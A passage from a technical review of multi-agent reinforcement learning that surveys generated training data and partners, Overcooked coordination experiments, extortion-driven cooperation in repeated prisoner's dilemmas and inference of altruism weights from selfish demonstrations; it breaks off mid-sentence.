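Hedman and colleagues compared CODA with two generators whose output doesn't change as the agents learn. One imitates the dataset, and the other favours episodes with a high estimated value for the team. In Twin Peaks, both left the agents stuck at zero, while CODA led them to a peak. Selecting good episodes doesn't by itself make the agents respond to each other. In the product game, the generator guided by team value did reach the best outcome, but only because one agent hit the edge of the allowed range and stopped there while the other caught up.

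The evidence from larger tasks is weaker. For simulated robots, Hedman and colleagues report the strongest gains on two datasets that contain expert behaviour, Replay and Good. But on Good, the scores with CODA, with unguided generation and with no generated data all lay between 7,186 and 7,208, with standard errors above 20, so the difference is negligible. On poorer data, CODA did no better than unguided generation. The researchers suggest that as the policies improve, the episodes they would produce fall outside what the recordings cover.

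*MASTARS*, which adds agents to a scene one at a time, gets much larger gains from a fixed set of generated samples. It keeps each agent's recorded path up to the moment with the highest estimated value, then generates a new continuation. The paths it has already finished for other agents stay fixed. A learned model of the environment then filters out continuations that look impossible. Averaged over three offline learners, adding the generated samples raised scores in simple movement tasks from about 30 to 41. In randomised StarCraft battles, the average win rate rose from 19% to 48%, compared with 25% for the best competing generators.

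The movement data generated by *MASTARS* were also more coordinated, with agents colliding in 8.4% of steps, compared with 13.3% to 42.0% for competing methods. Some of this advantage came from stricter filtering, because the competing methods needed looser thresholds to keep enough samples. Still, the gains show that generated samples can improve teamwork on these benchmarks without tracking the agents' policies, even if they can't resolve the ties built into the polynomial games. Neither paper tests its method against the other's.

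Other recent work improves the simulator itself. In *Puzzle it Out*, Sijia Li, Xinran Li and colleagues (2026) present one that first predicts what each agent will observe, then assembles those predictions into a state for the whole scene. On expert data from one StarCraft battle, an offline learner scored 19.13 with this simulator, 16.81 without a simulator and 15.63 with an inaccurate one, so generated experience can be worse than none. They also found that, on three robot tasks, sampling uncertain predictions less often gave scores 10 to 15% higher than lowering their rewards, possibly because a penalty compounds any error in the predicted reward.

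*Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its simulator with MOMA-PPO when neither the agents nor any part of the training process sees the full state. The new method scored highest in eight of twelve combinations of robot and dataset and second in the other four. Its advantage was largest on a walking robot with recordings from all stages of training, where it scored 63.6 and MOMA-PPO scored 26.5. Of the other four combinations, MOMA-PPO won two on another robot, and plain cloning won two with expert recordings, including by 106.0 to 85.4 on the walking robot. A simulator can therefore be unnecessary when the recorded team already performs well.

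### What if there is no team reward?

All of these methods use a team reward, which is either recorded in the data or, in the polynomial games, given by a formula. Because the agents share one reward, they have no conflict of interest and only need to find a good joint plan and stick to it. The two running examples show what happens under other kinds of reward, assuming that the simulator predicts perfectly and that the agents learn by practising together in it.

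| Rewards in the data | What each agent maximises | Doorway | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| one total for the team | the total | one goes, one waits | both cooperate |
| one per agent | the sum | one goes, one waits | both cooperate |
| one per agent | its own | one goes, one waits | both defect |
| none | nothing, until someone supplies a reward | undetermined | undetermined |

At the door, agents can keep their own rewards because they settle who goes first as they adapt to each other in practice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a more accurate simulator only makes it clearer to each agent that defecting gives it a higher reward.

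Adding up the agents' individual rewards changes the outcome, but the cooperation then comes from the designer's choice of objective, as it does with PegMARL. The designer also has to decide that one agent's reward of 5 is worth as much as another's. This is simple in a game with stated numbers but much harder for two drivers or two firms.

Imitation data usually contain no rewards. A simulator trained on such data might predict that two people stop moving once both are in the doorway, but it can't rank that result below an orderly crossing until someone writes down a reward or infers one from the recorded behaviour.

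### When the simulator has never seen cooperation

A team reward doesn't help if the simulator predicts the important outcomes incorrectly. In solo recordings at the narrow door, each expert goes and earns 10. A model trained on them might treat the two agents as independent and predict a total of 20 when both go. Taking turns earns a total of only 18, so agents practising in this simulator would learn to go together. In reality, they would jam and earn a total of 4. Checking whether the five networks disagree may not catch the mistake, because they all learned from the same solo crossings and may make the same wrong prediction.

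MOMA-PPO's safeguards would hinder learning to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the recordings show two selfish experts who always defect, and a designer has added their rewards to get a team reward. Every recorded round then has a team reward of 2. Because MOMA-PPO keeps predicted rewards within the recorded range, it would also assign 2 to mutual cooperation, whatever its networks predicted. Any disagreement among the networks about this unrecorded outcome would lower that figure. Agents trained to maximise the team reward would therefore have no reason to stop defecting.

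A few accidental cooperations in the recordings would help, but they could also lead to a plan in which one agent cooperates while the other exploits it. If each expert cooperates by mistake in 1% of rounds, 1,000 rounds will contain about 20 with a single cooperator, where the two payoffs total 5, and there is a 90% chance that none will contain mutual cooperation. The simulator would then cap its estimate for mutual cooperation at 5 and subtract a penalty for uncertainty, so a single cooperator would look better. Total welfare would rise from 2 to 5 per round, but the defector would receive all of it.

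Without the caps, the networks could predict a higher reward for mutual cooperation, but they could also predict rewards that don't exist. CODA wouldn't solve the problem either because, like CoDi, the method that combines solo policies with a cost function, it can't produce an action that has zero probability under its learned distribution.

Xiong and colleagues derive a bound that puts a price on rare cooperation. They define regret as the return that the learned policy loses compared with the best possible one. If the simulator's error shrinks in proportion to the amount of data, which they assume, then

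$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le 2R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\,K}{(1-\gamma)\,N}}.$$

$N$ is the number of recorded transitions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $R_{\max}$ sets the scale of the returns, and $K$ describes how quickly the simulator improves. $C$ is an upper bound on how many times as often the relevant policies visit any combination of state and joint action as the recordings do. If the two experts each cooperate by accident 5% of the time, mutual cooperation makes up 0.25% of the data, and a policy that always cooperates visits it 400 times as often. $C$ must then be at least 400, and the same guarantee takes 400 times as much data as it would if $C$ were 1. If the experts never cooperate, no finite $C$ exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

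## Can generated partners lead a learner to cooperate?

Practising with generated partners can teach a learner to cooperate. These partners are policies that act alongside the learner in a simulator. In one recent experiment, this practice worked even though every agent pursued only its own reward. The learner finds out by trial and error what works, so the designer doesn't have to decide which action it should copy, as they would with generated demonstrations.

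At the narrow door, a partner cloned from solo recordings always goes ahead. A learner training with it learns to wait because that brings a higher reward, and welfare rises from 4 to 18 even though no one wrote an example of waiting. But the learner has trained with only this kind of partner, so if it meets another learner trained the same way, both wait.

### Why the partners have to vary

Agents that practise only with copies of themselves have a similar weakness, because they settle on habits that new partners don't share. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tackled this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved every agent at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A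 new learner then practised with all 96 saved partners, which no longer changed. Separately trained agents can develop different habits, such as which side to pass on, and the earlier versions stand in for less skilled players.

Training with the unskilled partners helped the new learner. With a clone of human players as its teammate, its team delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues left the earlier versions out of its training. The same omission cut deliveries with an untrained teammate from 8.6 to 1.0. Varying the design of the partners' networks recovered only part of the loss, raising deliveries with the human clone to 7.0. Strouse and colleagues also report that, in a study with 114 people, agents trained with the full set of partners scored higher than agents trained with clones of human players, and that people preferred them as partners.

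### Sampling new partners from a model

A set of saved agents is still a finite list. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, train a model that can produce new partners. Their method, GAMMA, starts from recordings of pairs playing Overcooked. One network, the encoder, compresses a recording $\tau$ into 16 numbers, $z$, that summarise how a player behaved. Another network, the decoder, takes $z$ and the player's history so far and predicts its next action. Training maximises

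$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution over summaries, $p$ is the decoder's prediction and $\tau_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. The sum of logarithms is the objective of behavioural cloning, except that the clone also knows the player's style. The KL term keeps the styles close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, so that a style drawn at random usually decodes into a plausible player.

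For every practice game, GAMMA draws a new $z$ and uses the decoder as the partner. The learner, or "cooperator", improves by reinforcement learning on the shared reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[V(\pi, \mu_z)\big].$$

Here $\mu_z$ is the partner with style $z$, and $V$ is the reward the two earn together. The model learned mostly from 100,000 simulated games, but if a few dozen human recordings are available, the designer can retrain it slightly on them and draw styles from around the human average.

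Liang and colleagues had 80 people play one-minute rounds with the trained agents in two complicated kitchens. The table gives the average team score for agents that had practised with the original partners and for agents that had practised with partners generated by a model trained on the original partners' play.

| Original partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-Strategy Counter, direct | Multi-Strategy Counter, generated |
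|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved self-play agents (the method of Strouse and colleagues) | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| Agents trained to be incompatible (CoMeDi) | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Agents trained to behave differently (MEP) | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Clones of people | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP agents plus human data | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

The generator raised the score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, although the gain for MEP in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant. Combining simulated and human data gave the best score in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report that this combination beat the most competitive earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but its lead over the best direct score in each kitchen is 20% and 9%, and the 9% lead is not significant. Clones of people were also better practice partners than the saved self-play agents in both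 kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues found.

The generator couldn't produce behaviour that was missing from its training data. In Multi-Strategy Counter, cooks can make onion or tomato soup, and adding the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. The CoMeDi agents never learned to use tomatoes, so a generator trained on their games never produced a partner that did. The learner trained with those partners scored only 34.7 with people.

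### Searching for difficult partners

Drawing partners at random wastes practice on those the learner already handles well. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds an adversary that looks for partners the learner handles badly. The adversary could end up producing partners who refuse to help. The paper's method, GOAT, limits this risk by freezing the generator, so the adversary can choose the style $z$ but can't change how the decoder turns a style into behaviour.

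GOAT rewards the adversary for a high regret,

$$\text{Regret}(\mu_z, \pi) = V(\mu_z, \mu_z) - V(\mu_z, \pi),$$

which is how much better the partner does with a copy of itself than with the learner. A partner that can't play at all has low regret, because it does badly with its copy too. When Chaudhary and colleagues rewarded the adversary just for making the team score low, it mostly kept choosing incompetent partners, including one that stood still in a corner. The learner trained that way did worse with a clone of human players.

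Suppose a partner at the narrow door goes when it is on the left and waits when it is on the right. Paired with a copy of itself, it achieves a welfare of 18. If the learner has the opposite habit, the two jam when the partner is on the left and both wait when it is on the right, so welfare averages 7. The regret is the difference, 11, so the adversary picks this partner and the learner has to adapt to an unfamiliar convention.

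GOAT's regret works only when the generated partners already cooperate with copies of themselves, and partners cloned from solo recordings wouldn't. A partner that always goes jams with its copy, for a welfare of 4. If the learner also always goes, it jams with the partner too, so regret is zero. The adversary would then gain nothing by choosing this partner, even though the learner could raise welfare by 14 if it learned to wait.

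Chaudhary and colleagues trained the generator in their method, GOAT, on MEP agents, which cooperate. In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method on the Multi-Strategy Counter layout. On the Counter Circuit layout, its score did not differ significantly from GAMMA's, perhaps because both were close to the best possible score.

### Partners that sabotage strangers

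All of this depends on having a varied population. A common way to build one is to train each agent to do well with its copy and badly with every other agent in the population, so that they develop different conventions. The agents can instead learn to recognise when their partner is not their copy and then play to lower the score. Such agents are useless as practice partners because nothing the learner does will help.

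In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) remove the shortcut by changing where practice games start. They let two different agents play, take a situation that arises, and use a simulator to continue from there with an agent and its copy. The agent then can't treat an odd situation as proof that its partner is a stranger, and if it ruins the game, it will sometimes ruin one with its copy, which it is supposed to win.

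"Learning Cooperative Policies from Selfish Demonstrations through Data Augmentation" measures sabotage in a simple task where two points must meet at one of four landmarks. The game ends if either point leaves the arena, so an agent can sabotage it by leaving. In a population of eight agents, an earlier method called LIPO produced sabotage in 59% of games between different agents. CoMeDi, which also continues some mixed games with copies, produced it in 9%, and the new method in 1.1%. The new method's agents did worse with copies of themselves than CoMeDi's did, however, with an average reward of 21.5 against 30.7. The simulator in this test used the task's exact equations of motion.

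For Overcooked, Loo and colleagues replaced the exact equations with a learned simulator. On average, agents delivered 12.4 dishes with their copies and 0.4 with other members of the population, a wider gap than with LIPO or CoMeDi. The gap could reflect different conventions or remaining sabotage. They did not measure sabotage here because it is hard to define in a complicated game. Learners trained with the new population scored about as well with 40 human partners as learners trained with the older populations.

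The main benefit was that agents after the first needed fewer training steps. Training the simulator and the first agent took 20 to 80 million steps, depending on the kitchen, but each further agent took only 2 to 6 million. The simulator did not help with every kind of population. Learners that practised with MEP agents trained in the simulator delivered 3.4 dishes on average, compared with 6.3 for learners that practised with ordinary MEP agents. Loo and colleagues suspect that errors in the simulated games compounded.

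### When every agent keeps its own reward

In all these Overcooked experiments, the two players receive the same reward, so the results concern coordination. The agents sabotage games only because their training objective rewards them for failing with unfamiliar partners, not because they are selfish. In the one-step prisoner's dilemma, a learner that maximized its own reward would defect against every generated partner, however varied the partners were.

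When the dilemma is repeated, partners can react to the learner's earlier choices, so variety among partners can matter even to a self-interested learner. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on games of 100 rounds. In each round, both agents get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and its partner loses 1. Each agent maximises its own reward and chooses its actions using the full history of the game.

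A learning agent plays half of its games with another learning agent and half with a randomly generated partner. Each random partner has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The learner is not told which kind of partner it has.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. One, A2C, is a standard method that adjusts the policy towards actions that did better than expected. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own actions. The agent uses the network as a simulator to play each option forward for 15 rounds, then chooses with probabilities

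$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto p(a \mid h)\,\exp\big(\beta\, \hat Q(h, a)\big),$$

where $h$ is the history, $p$ is the network's prediction of the agent's own action, $\hat Q$ is the estimated future reward and $\beta$ controls how strongly reward changes the choice. The network then learns from the new games and the cycle repeats.

Learning agents came to cooperate with one another under both algorithms, in results averaged over ten random starts. When the random partners were removed, the agents defected against one another. For PPI, this test also replaced the initial training games with random sequences of actions, but agents trained with A2C, which has no such games, also defected. Telling the agents whom they were playing led to mutual defection too, even with the random partners present. The random partners therefore helped only when agents had to work out from a partner's behaviour how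 to respond to it.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

The proposed explanation comes from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Google paper with some of the same authors. The explanation relies on extortion, a kind of strategy in which a player cooperates just often enough to make cooperation its partner's best reply, while keeping the larger share.

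For example, suppose an extorter in the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. In the long run, a partner that always defects earns 1 per round, one that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 1.7, and one that always cooperates earns 1.8. A partner that adapts to its own advantage will therefore end up always cooperating, and the extorter will earn 3.8 per round.

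If two such extorters play each other, they sooner or later both defect in the same round, after which neither cooperates again and each earns 1. Either could do better by cooperating more, since constant cooperation earns 1.8 even against an extorter. If both cooperate more, they approach the 3 that each would earn from mutual cooperation. Both therefore have an incentive to cooperate more, but this doesn't prove that learning will always lead to mutual cooperation.

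Meulemans and colleagues studied this with two kinds of learner. A naive learner updates its policy after each batch of games to earn more in the next. A learning-aware agent sees a long series of games and maximises its total reward over all of them,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M} V_i\big(\pi_i^{m}, \pi_{-i}^{m}\big)\right],$$

where $\pi_{-i}^{m}$ is the other agent's policy in game $m$. Because that policy changes as the other agent learns, the learning-aware agent can accept a lower reward now to make its partner more cooperative later.

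Their experiments followed the pattern of the extortion example. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive ones, even when they started out always defecting. Two agents that had learned extortion then became cooperative when they trained against each other. Learning-aware agents also cooperated with one another in a group that included naive agents, but never escaped mutual defection in a group without them. Cooperation therefore depended on the naive agents, whose short-sighted selfishness gave the others a reason to try something besides defecting.

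The result depends on measuring influence correctly. When a naive learner updates its policy using a batch of $B$ parallel games, one action has an effect of only about $1/B$ on the update, but the update affects all $B$ games that follow. M-FOS, an earlier training rule, gave too little weight to those later games, and the agents it trained with the same network ended up defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues also tested a richer game, CleanUp-lite, in which two players harvest apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. A player can leave the cleaning to the other and can temporarily freeze the other with a beam. When playing with each other, agents trained with the new rule in a mixed group earned more, shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less than agents trained with older rules. These results come from five random starts.

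Weis and colleagues' contribution is to do without separate naive learners. An agent that has practised with many partners adapts within a single game, without any change to its network, and this can make it vulnerable to extortion in the same way. They checked the explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against random partners. In test games, it quickly found the best reply to whichever strategy it faced.
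2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. With A2C, the extorter earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 that mutual cooperation pays. With PPI, it earned about 0.9.
3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and training then reinforced the change.

With PPI, both extorters became cooperative. With A2C, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. A2C reached cooperation in the full mixture of partners, so the isolated test of the last stage is the weakest part of the evidence for A2C.

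These agents learn to cooperate conditionally. Partway through training, they already defected often once they had identified a partner that wouldn't retaliate or reciprocate. This should protect them from exploitation, unlike a clone trained on added samples of cooperation, which keeps cooperating while the selfish expert exploits it. It also means that they have learned when cooperation raises their own reward, rather than to care about anyone else's. In a dilemma played only once, they would have no reason to cooperate. Even with 100 rounds, a perfect reasoner that knew the length of the game would defect in every round, reasoning backward from the last. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as a good approximation of an endless game because their small networks don't reason this way.

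### Would selfish recordings supply the right partners?

None of these experiments used partners generated from selfish recordings alone. Whether such partners would lead a learner to cooperate depends on how the recorded experts react to others. Suppose a generated partner cooperates with probability $u$ after the learner cooperates and with probability $v$ after the learner defects. In the running example, a learner that always cooperates earns $3u$ per round in the long run, and one that always defects earns $1 + 4v$.

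| Generated partner | $u$ | $v$ | Constant cooperation earns | Constant defection earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clone of experts who always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| clone of experts who defect 90% of the time, at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| clone of experts who copy the other's last move | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| average over partners drawn at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Partners cloned from constant defectors teach the learner only to defect. Neither expert ever cooperated, so the recordings don't show how they would react to cooperation, and taking $u$ to be zero assumes that the clone extrapolates from what it has seen. A partner that occasionally cooperates at random doesn't help either, because the learner's choices don't affect when it cooperates.

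Selfish experts who meet repeatedly may have learned to copy each other's last move, since retaliation protects them and cooperation benefits them. Clones trained on recordings of such experts would be useful partners if the recordings include some defections and the responses to them. If the experts always cooperated, a clone would have no examples of retaliation to learn from.

Constant cooperation earns more than constant defection with only one in six randomly drawn partners, so a learner that had to treat them all alike would defect. Variety helps because the learner can identify the responsive partners during the game and treat them differently. This fits Weis and colleagues' finding that cooperation disappeared when agents no longer had to work out which partners were responsive.

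A generative model probably wouldn't create the missing reactions by itself. In a small test, Chaudhary and colleagues trained their generator on four cooperative policies for a one-step game and varied the style $z$ across its range. The generator produced only those four kinds of behaviour. This limit helps GOAT by keeping the adversary from producing saboteurs. With selfish recordings, it would also keep the generator from producing partners that reciprocate, much as the model trained on CoMeDi agents never produced a tomato cook.

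The short-sighted agents in Meulemans and colleagues' mixed groups were selfish too, but they were still learning, so how others treated them changed their later behavior. A clone of a finished expert doesn't learn in this way. Recordings made throughout an expert's training might capture that learning, as the saved agents of Strouse and colleagues capture different levels of skill. To be useful here, though, the generator would have to reproduce how the expert changed in response to its partners, as well as the separate stages of its training.

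A designer could also add randomly generated partners to the selfish ones, without an altruism weight or a team reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, five random numbers are enough to define each random partner. In a kitchen or on a road, a random policy would mostly wander, so selfish recordings could help teach partners to move competently. The reasons to cooperate would still come from the random partners and the repeated game.

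Selfish recordings could also slow the learner if they shaped its starting policy. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, PPI begins with 200,000 games between random partners, in which cooperation is common. Like CoDi, the method for combining solo policies, PPI can never choose an action that starts with zero probability, and even a small probability would grow slowly. With $\beta = 0.01$ and rewards between −1 and 2, an agent looking 15 rounds ahead can multiply its odds of cooperating by at most about 1.6 each time it applies the formula. An agent that starts out selfish can sometimes still learn to cooperate, since Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents escaped constant defection by practising with naive learners. But their calculation used the exact effect of each change in policy on expected reward, which an agent learning from sampled games has to estimate.

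## Is an explicit model of altruism needed?

An agent doesn't need a model of altruism when cooperating is already in its own interest, as it is at the narrow door or in a long repeated game. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, cooperating is never in a player's own interest, so the training method must add some concern for the other player. The most direct way is to infer what each selfish expert wants, then train a new agent that also values what the others want. Villin and Dimitrakakis did this in their simulated kitchen. Most of the several other methods that appear to avoid an altruism term either include one implicitly or introduce it through the choice of training data.

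### What raising the weight does

In the explicit approach, each agent $i$ has an intrinsic reward $r_i$, which is what it wants for itself, and an altruism weight $\lambda_i$. In a group of $n$ agents, it acts to maximise

$$R_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = r_i(s, a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq i} r_k(s, a_k).$$

Dividing by $n-1$ means the weight applies to the average of the others' rewards. Each agent maximises welfare when its weight is $n-1$, which is 1 with two agents. If every agent has a weight of −1, the effective rewards add up to zero and the game becomes purely competitive.

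The running examples show how much altruism each game requires. The table gives the stable outcomes when both agents have the same weight and neither chooses at random.

| Altruism weight | Doorway | Welfare | Prisoner's dilemma | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | both go | 4 | both defect | 2 |
| 0 | one goes, one waits | 18 | both defect | 2 |
| 0.5 | one goes, one waits | 18 | one cooperates, one defects | 5 |
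| 1 | one goes, one waits | 18 | both cooperate | 6 |

At the door, any weight above −0.75 gives the best outcome, so even mildly spiteful agents take turns once they can see each other. In the dilemma, the weight has no effect below 0.25, and mutual cooperation becomes stable only at two thirds. Between those values, an agent cooperates only with a partner that defects. At a weight of 0.5, for example, it scores 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 4.5 for cooperating, but against a defector it scores 2.5 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting.

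Psychologists had this idea long before machine learning did. Villin and Dimitrakakis take their scale from a 1966 paper by Jack Sawyer, and driving researchers often use a close relative called social value orientation. It expresses the same trade-off as an angle $\theta$:

$$R_i = \cos\theta \; r_i + \sin\theta \; r_{\text{others}}.$$

An angle of 0° is pure self-interest, 45° gives both parts equal weight, and 90° ignores the agent's own reward. For two agents, $\lambda = \tan\theta$, so cooperation in the dilemma becomes stable at about 34°. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, describes how researchers have used the angle to plan around other drivers after estimating how considerate each one is, and to coordinate cars on highways.

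### Why one group of experts isn't enough

Setting the weight is easy once the intrinsic rewards are known. But recordings show only actions, and an action can reflect either part of the effective reward.

Villin and Dimitrakakis begin their analysis by assuming that experts choose better actions more often but not always:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_i(s, a)\big),$$

where $Q_i$ is the effective reward that agent $i$ can expect from now on if it takes action $a$, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. How often an expert picks the worse action then shows how much worse it is. If an expert takes one action 7.4 times as often as another and $\beta = 1$, the difference in value is $\log 7.4 = 2$.

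Suppose a chef hands an ingredient to a colleague, and the recorded frequencies show that handing it over is worth 2 more to the chef than keeping it. If the colleague gains 3 from the ingredient, and $u$ is what the chef gains directly, then

$$u + 3\lambda = 2.$$

The chef might enjoy handing things over and care nothing for the colleague ($u = 2$, $\lambda = 0$), or dislike it and care a lot ($u = -1$, $\lambda = 1$). More recordings of the same pair would only measure the difference in value, 2, more precisely. If the chef also works with someone who has no use for the ingredient, and the difference in value there is 0.5, then that colleague gains nothing and $u = 0.5$. The first pair then gives $\lambda = 0.5$. This calculation assumes that the colleagues' gains are known. In practice they have to be inferred too, which is why every agent must appear in more than one group.

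A further ambiguity remains even if the altruism weights are known. Let $\phi$ be any score attached to situations, and add to an agent's reward

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(s')] - \phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. Over a whole episode these additions cancel, except for the score of the starting situation, so the agent behaves exactly as before. Observing that behaviour can't rule out any choice of $\phi$. But the next situation depends on what the partners do, so an addition that cancels with one set of partners generally won't cancel with another. Different groups therefore rule out different false explanations.

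Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each agent appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, the recordings determine the altruism weights exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. They define "differently enough" precisely, in terms of how each action changes the situation in the two groups. This need not require many extra recordings, because adding one agent to a group of $n$ makes it possible to form three groups in which everyone appears at least twice. The condition is hard to check with real data, so they suggest using whatever groups are available.

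The theorem is consistent with the earlier proof that two different games can leave identical recordings, because this method also needs the rules of the game, in the form of the transition function. The method also needs experts who make mistakes. If selfish experts defect in every round, their choices don't show how much reward they would have lost by cooperating.

The model also makes the strong assumptions that the experts know one another's intrinsic rewards and treat every partner with the same degree of altruism. The doorway game is a counterexample to Villin and Dimitrakakis's claim that this model of noisy choice has a single equilibrium for given rewards. With $\beta = 1$, the game has one equilibrium in which the left-hand agent goes 99% of the time and the right-hand agent almost never does, and another with the roles reversed. Multiple equilibria are less of a problem for working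 backwards from observed choices than for methods that have to predict which equilibrium the experts will play.

### Two ways of inferring the weights

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two methods for estimating the rewards and weights. Both are Bayesian, meaning they start with a broad range of possible explanations and assign higher probabilities to those that fit the recordings.

The direct reward posterior method proposes a full set of intrinsic rewards and altruism weights, computes the noisy equilibrium each group would play under them, and checks how probable the recorded actions would be in that equilibrium. Computing all those equilibria is slow, and the method fails if the experts weren't playing such an equilibrium.

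The policy-oriented reward posterior avoids this by splitting the work into two steps:

1. For each group, infer a range of policies that could have produced the recordings, and draw samples from it.
2. Propose a set of rewards and weights, and measure how far each sampled policy is from being a sensible response under them. The smaller the gap, the more plausible the proposal.

Leaving out an average over possible values of $\beta$, the plausibility of a proposal $R$ is roughly

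$$P(R) \prod_{g} \sum_{k} \exp\big(-c\, \Delta_R(\hat\pi_{g,k})\big),$$

where $\hat\pi_{g,k}$ is the $k$-th sampled policy for group $g$, $\Delta_R$ is the gap, and $c$ sets how strictly the method expects experts to behave well. One version measures the gap as the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone, which is a noisy-choice version of exploitability. The other, called the policy stability gap, compares each agent's choices with the noisy best response to its partners:

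$$\Delta_R(\pi) = \max_i \sum_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\sigma_i(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad \sigma_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_i(s,a)\big).$$

This is much cheaper because it only requires evaluating the current policies, without searching for better ones.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the methods on randomly generated games with three players and 512 situations. The players were drawn from four agents, so there were four possible groups. The table shows the error in the inferred altruism weights, scaled so that random guessing scores 1. MAMQL and MAAIRL are existing methods that Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted to infer altruism weights but not to combine groups. Every method had the same total number of recordings.

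| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Policy-oriented, gain from deviating | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

Dividing the same number of recordings among four groups cut the best method's error by more than 90%. The direct method's good result with one group is surprising, since in theory one group leaves the answer ambiguous. It may have helped that the method starts by assuming rewards are zero unless the data suggest otherwise, since most rewards in these games may well have been zero. The direct method did less well in four-player games, where its results got worse with more recordings.

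### From antisocial chefs to a helpful partner

In the kitchen experiment, an agent learns to be helpful from selfish or slightly antisocial demonstrators, whose altruism weights lie between −0.25 and 0. Three chefs work two at a time. One earns a reward for delivering dishes, one for cooking, and one for both. The learner receives 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three possible pairs.

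Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that maximised

$$\hat r_1 + \lambda_{\text{AI}}\, \hat r_2,$$

where the hats mark inferred rewards, agent 1 is the chef it replaced and agent 2 is the remaining chef. They varied $\lambda_{\text{AI}}$ from −8 to 8 and let the remaining chef pursue its own reward. For comparison, they trained an ideal partner that knew the true rewards. The last column below shows how far the remaining chef's results with the AI differed from its results with the ideal partner, averaged over all the weights.

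| Method | Error in altruism weights | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policy-oriented, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | 0.548 |

With three pairs, the AI partner followed the ideal one closely across the whole range of altruism, including high levels that no demonstrator had shown. Cloning was bound to do badly in this test because a clone behaves the same way whatever weight the designer chooses. These results come from five random starts in a small kitchen with simulated chefs.

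The inferred altruism weights may matter less than the intrinsic rewards. If random guessing means drawing a weight uniformly between −5 and 5, the range the method allows, an error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.3. That is larger than the width of the range the chefs' true weights were drawn from, so guessing zero for every chef would have been more accurate. But the designer replaces the inferred weight with a new one, so a small error in it does no harm. Separating out the weight is useful mainly because it leaves a clean estimate of each chef's intrinsic rewards.

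Because MAMQL got that estimate wrong, the remaining chef did no better when Villin and Dimitrakakis raised the AI's intended altruism, and in some cases it did worse. Suppose a spiteful chef sometimes stands in front of the pot to stop a colleague from cooking. If the learner attributes this to the chef's own tastes, it will infer that the chef likes the pot to be idle. An AI trained to help this chef will then try to keep the pot idle too, and will try harder as its altruism weight increases.

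Even a small amount of leftover spite becomes serious at high weights. If the learner mistakes $r_2 - 0.25\, r_1$ for the second chef's intrinsic reward, the AI maximises

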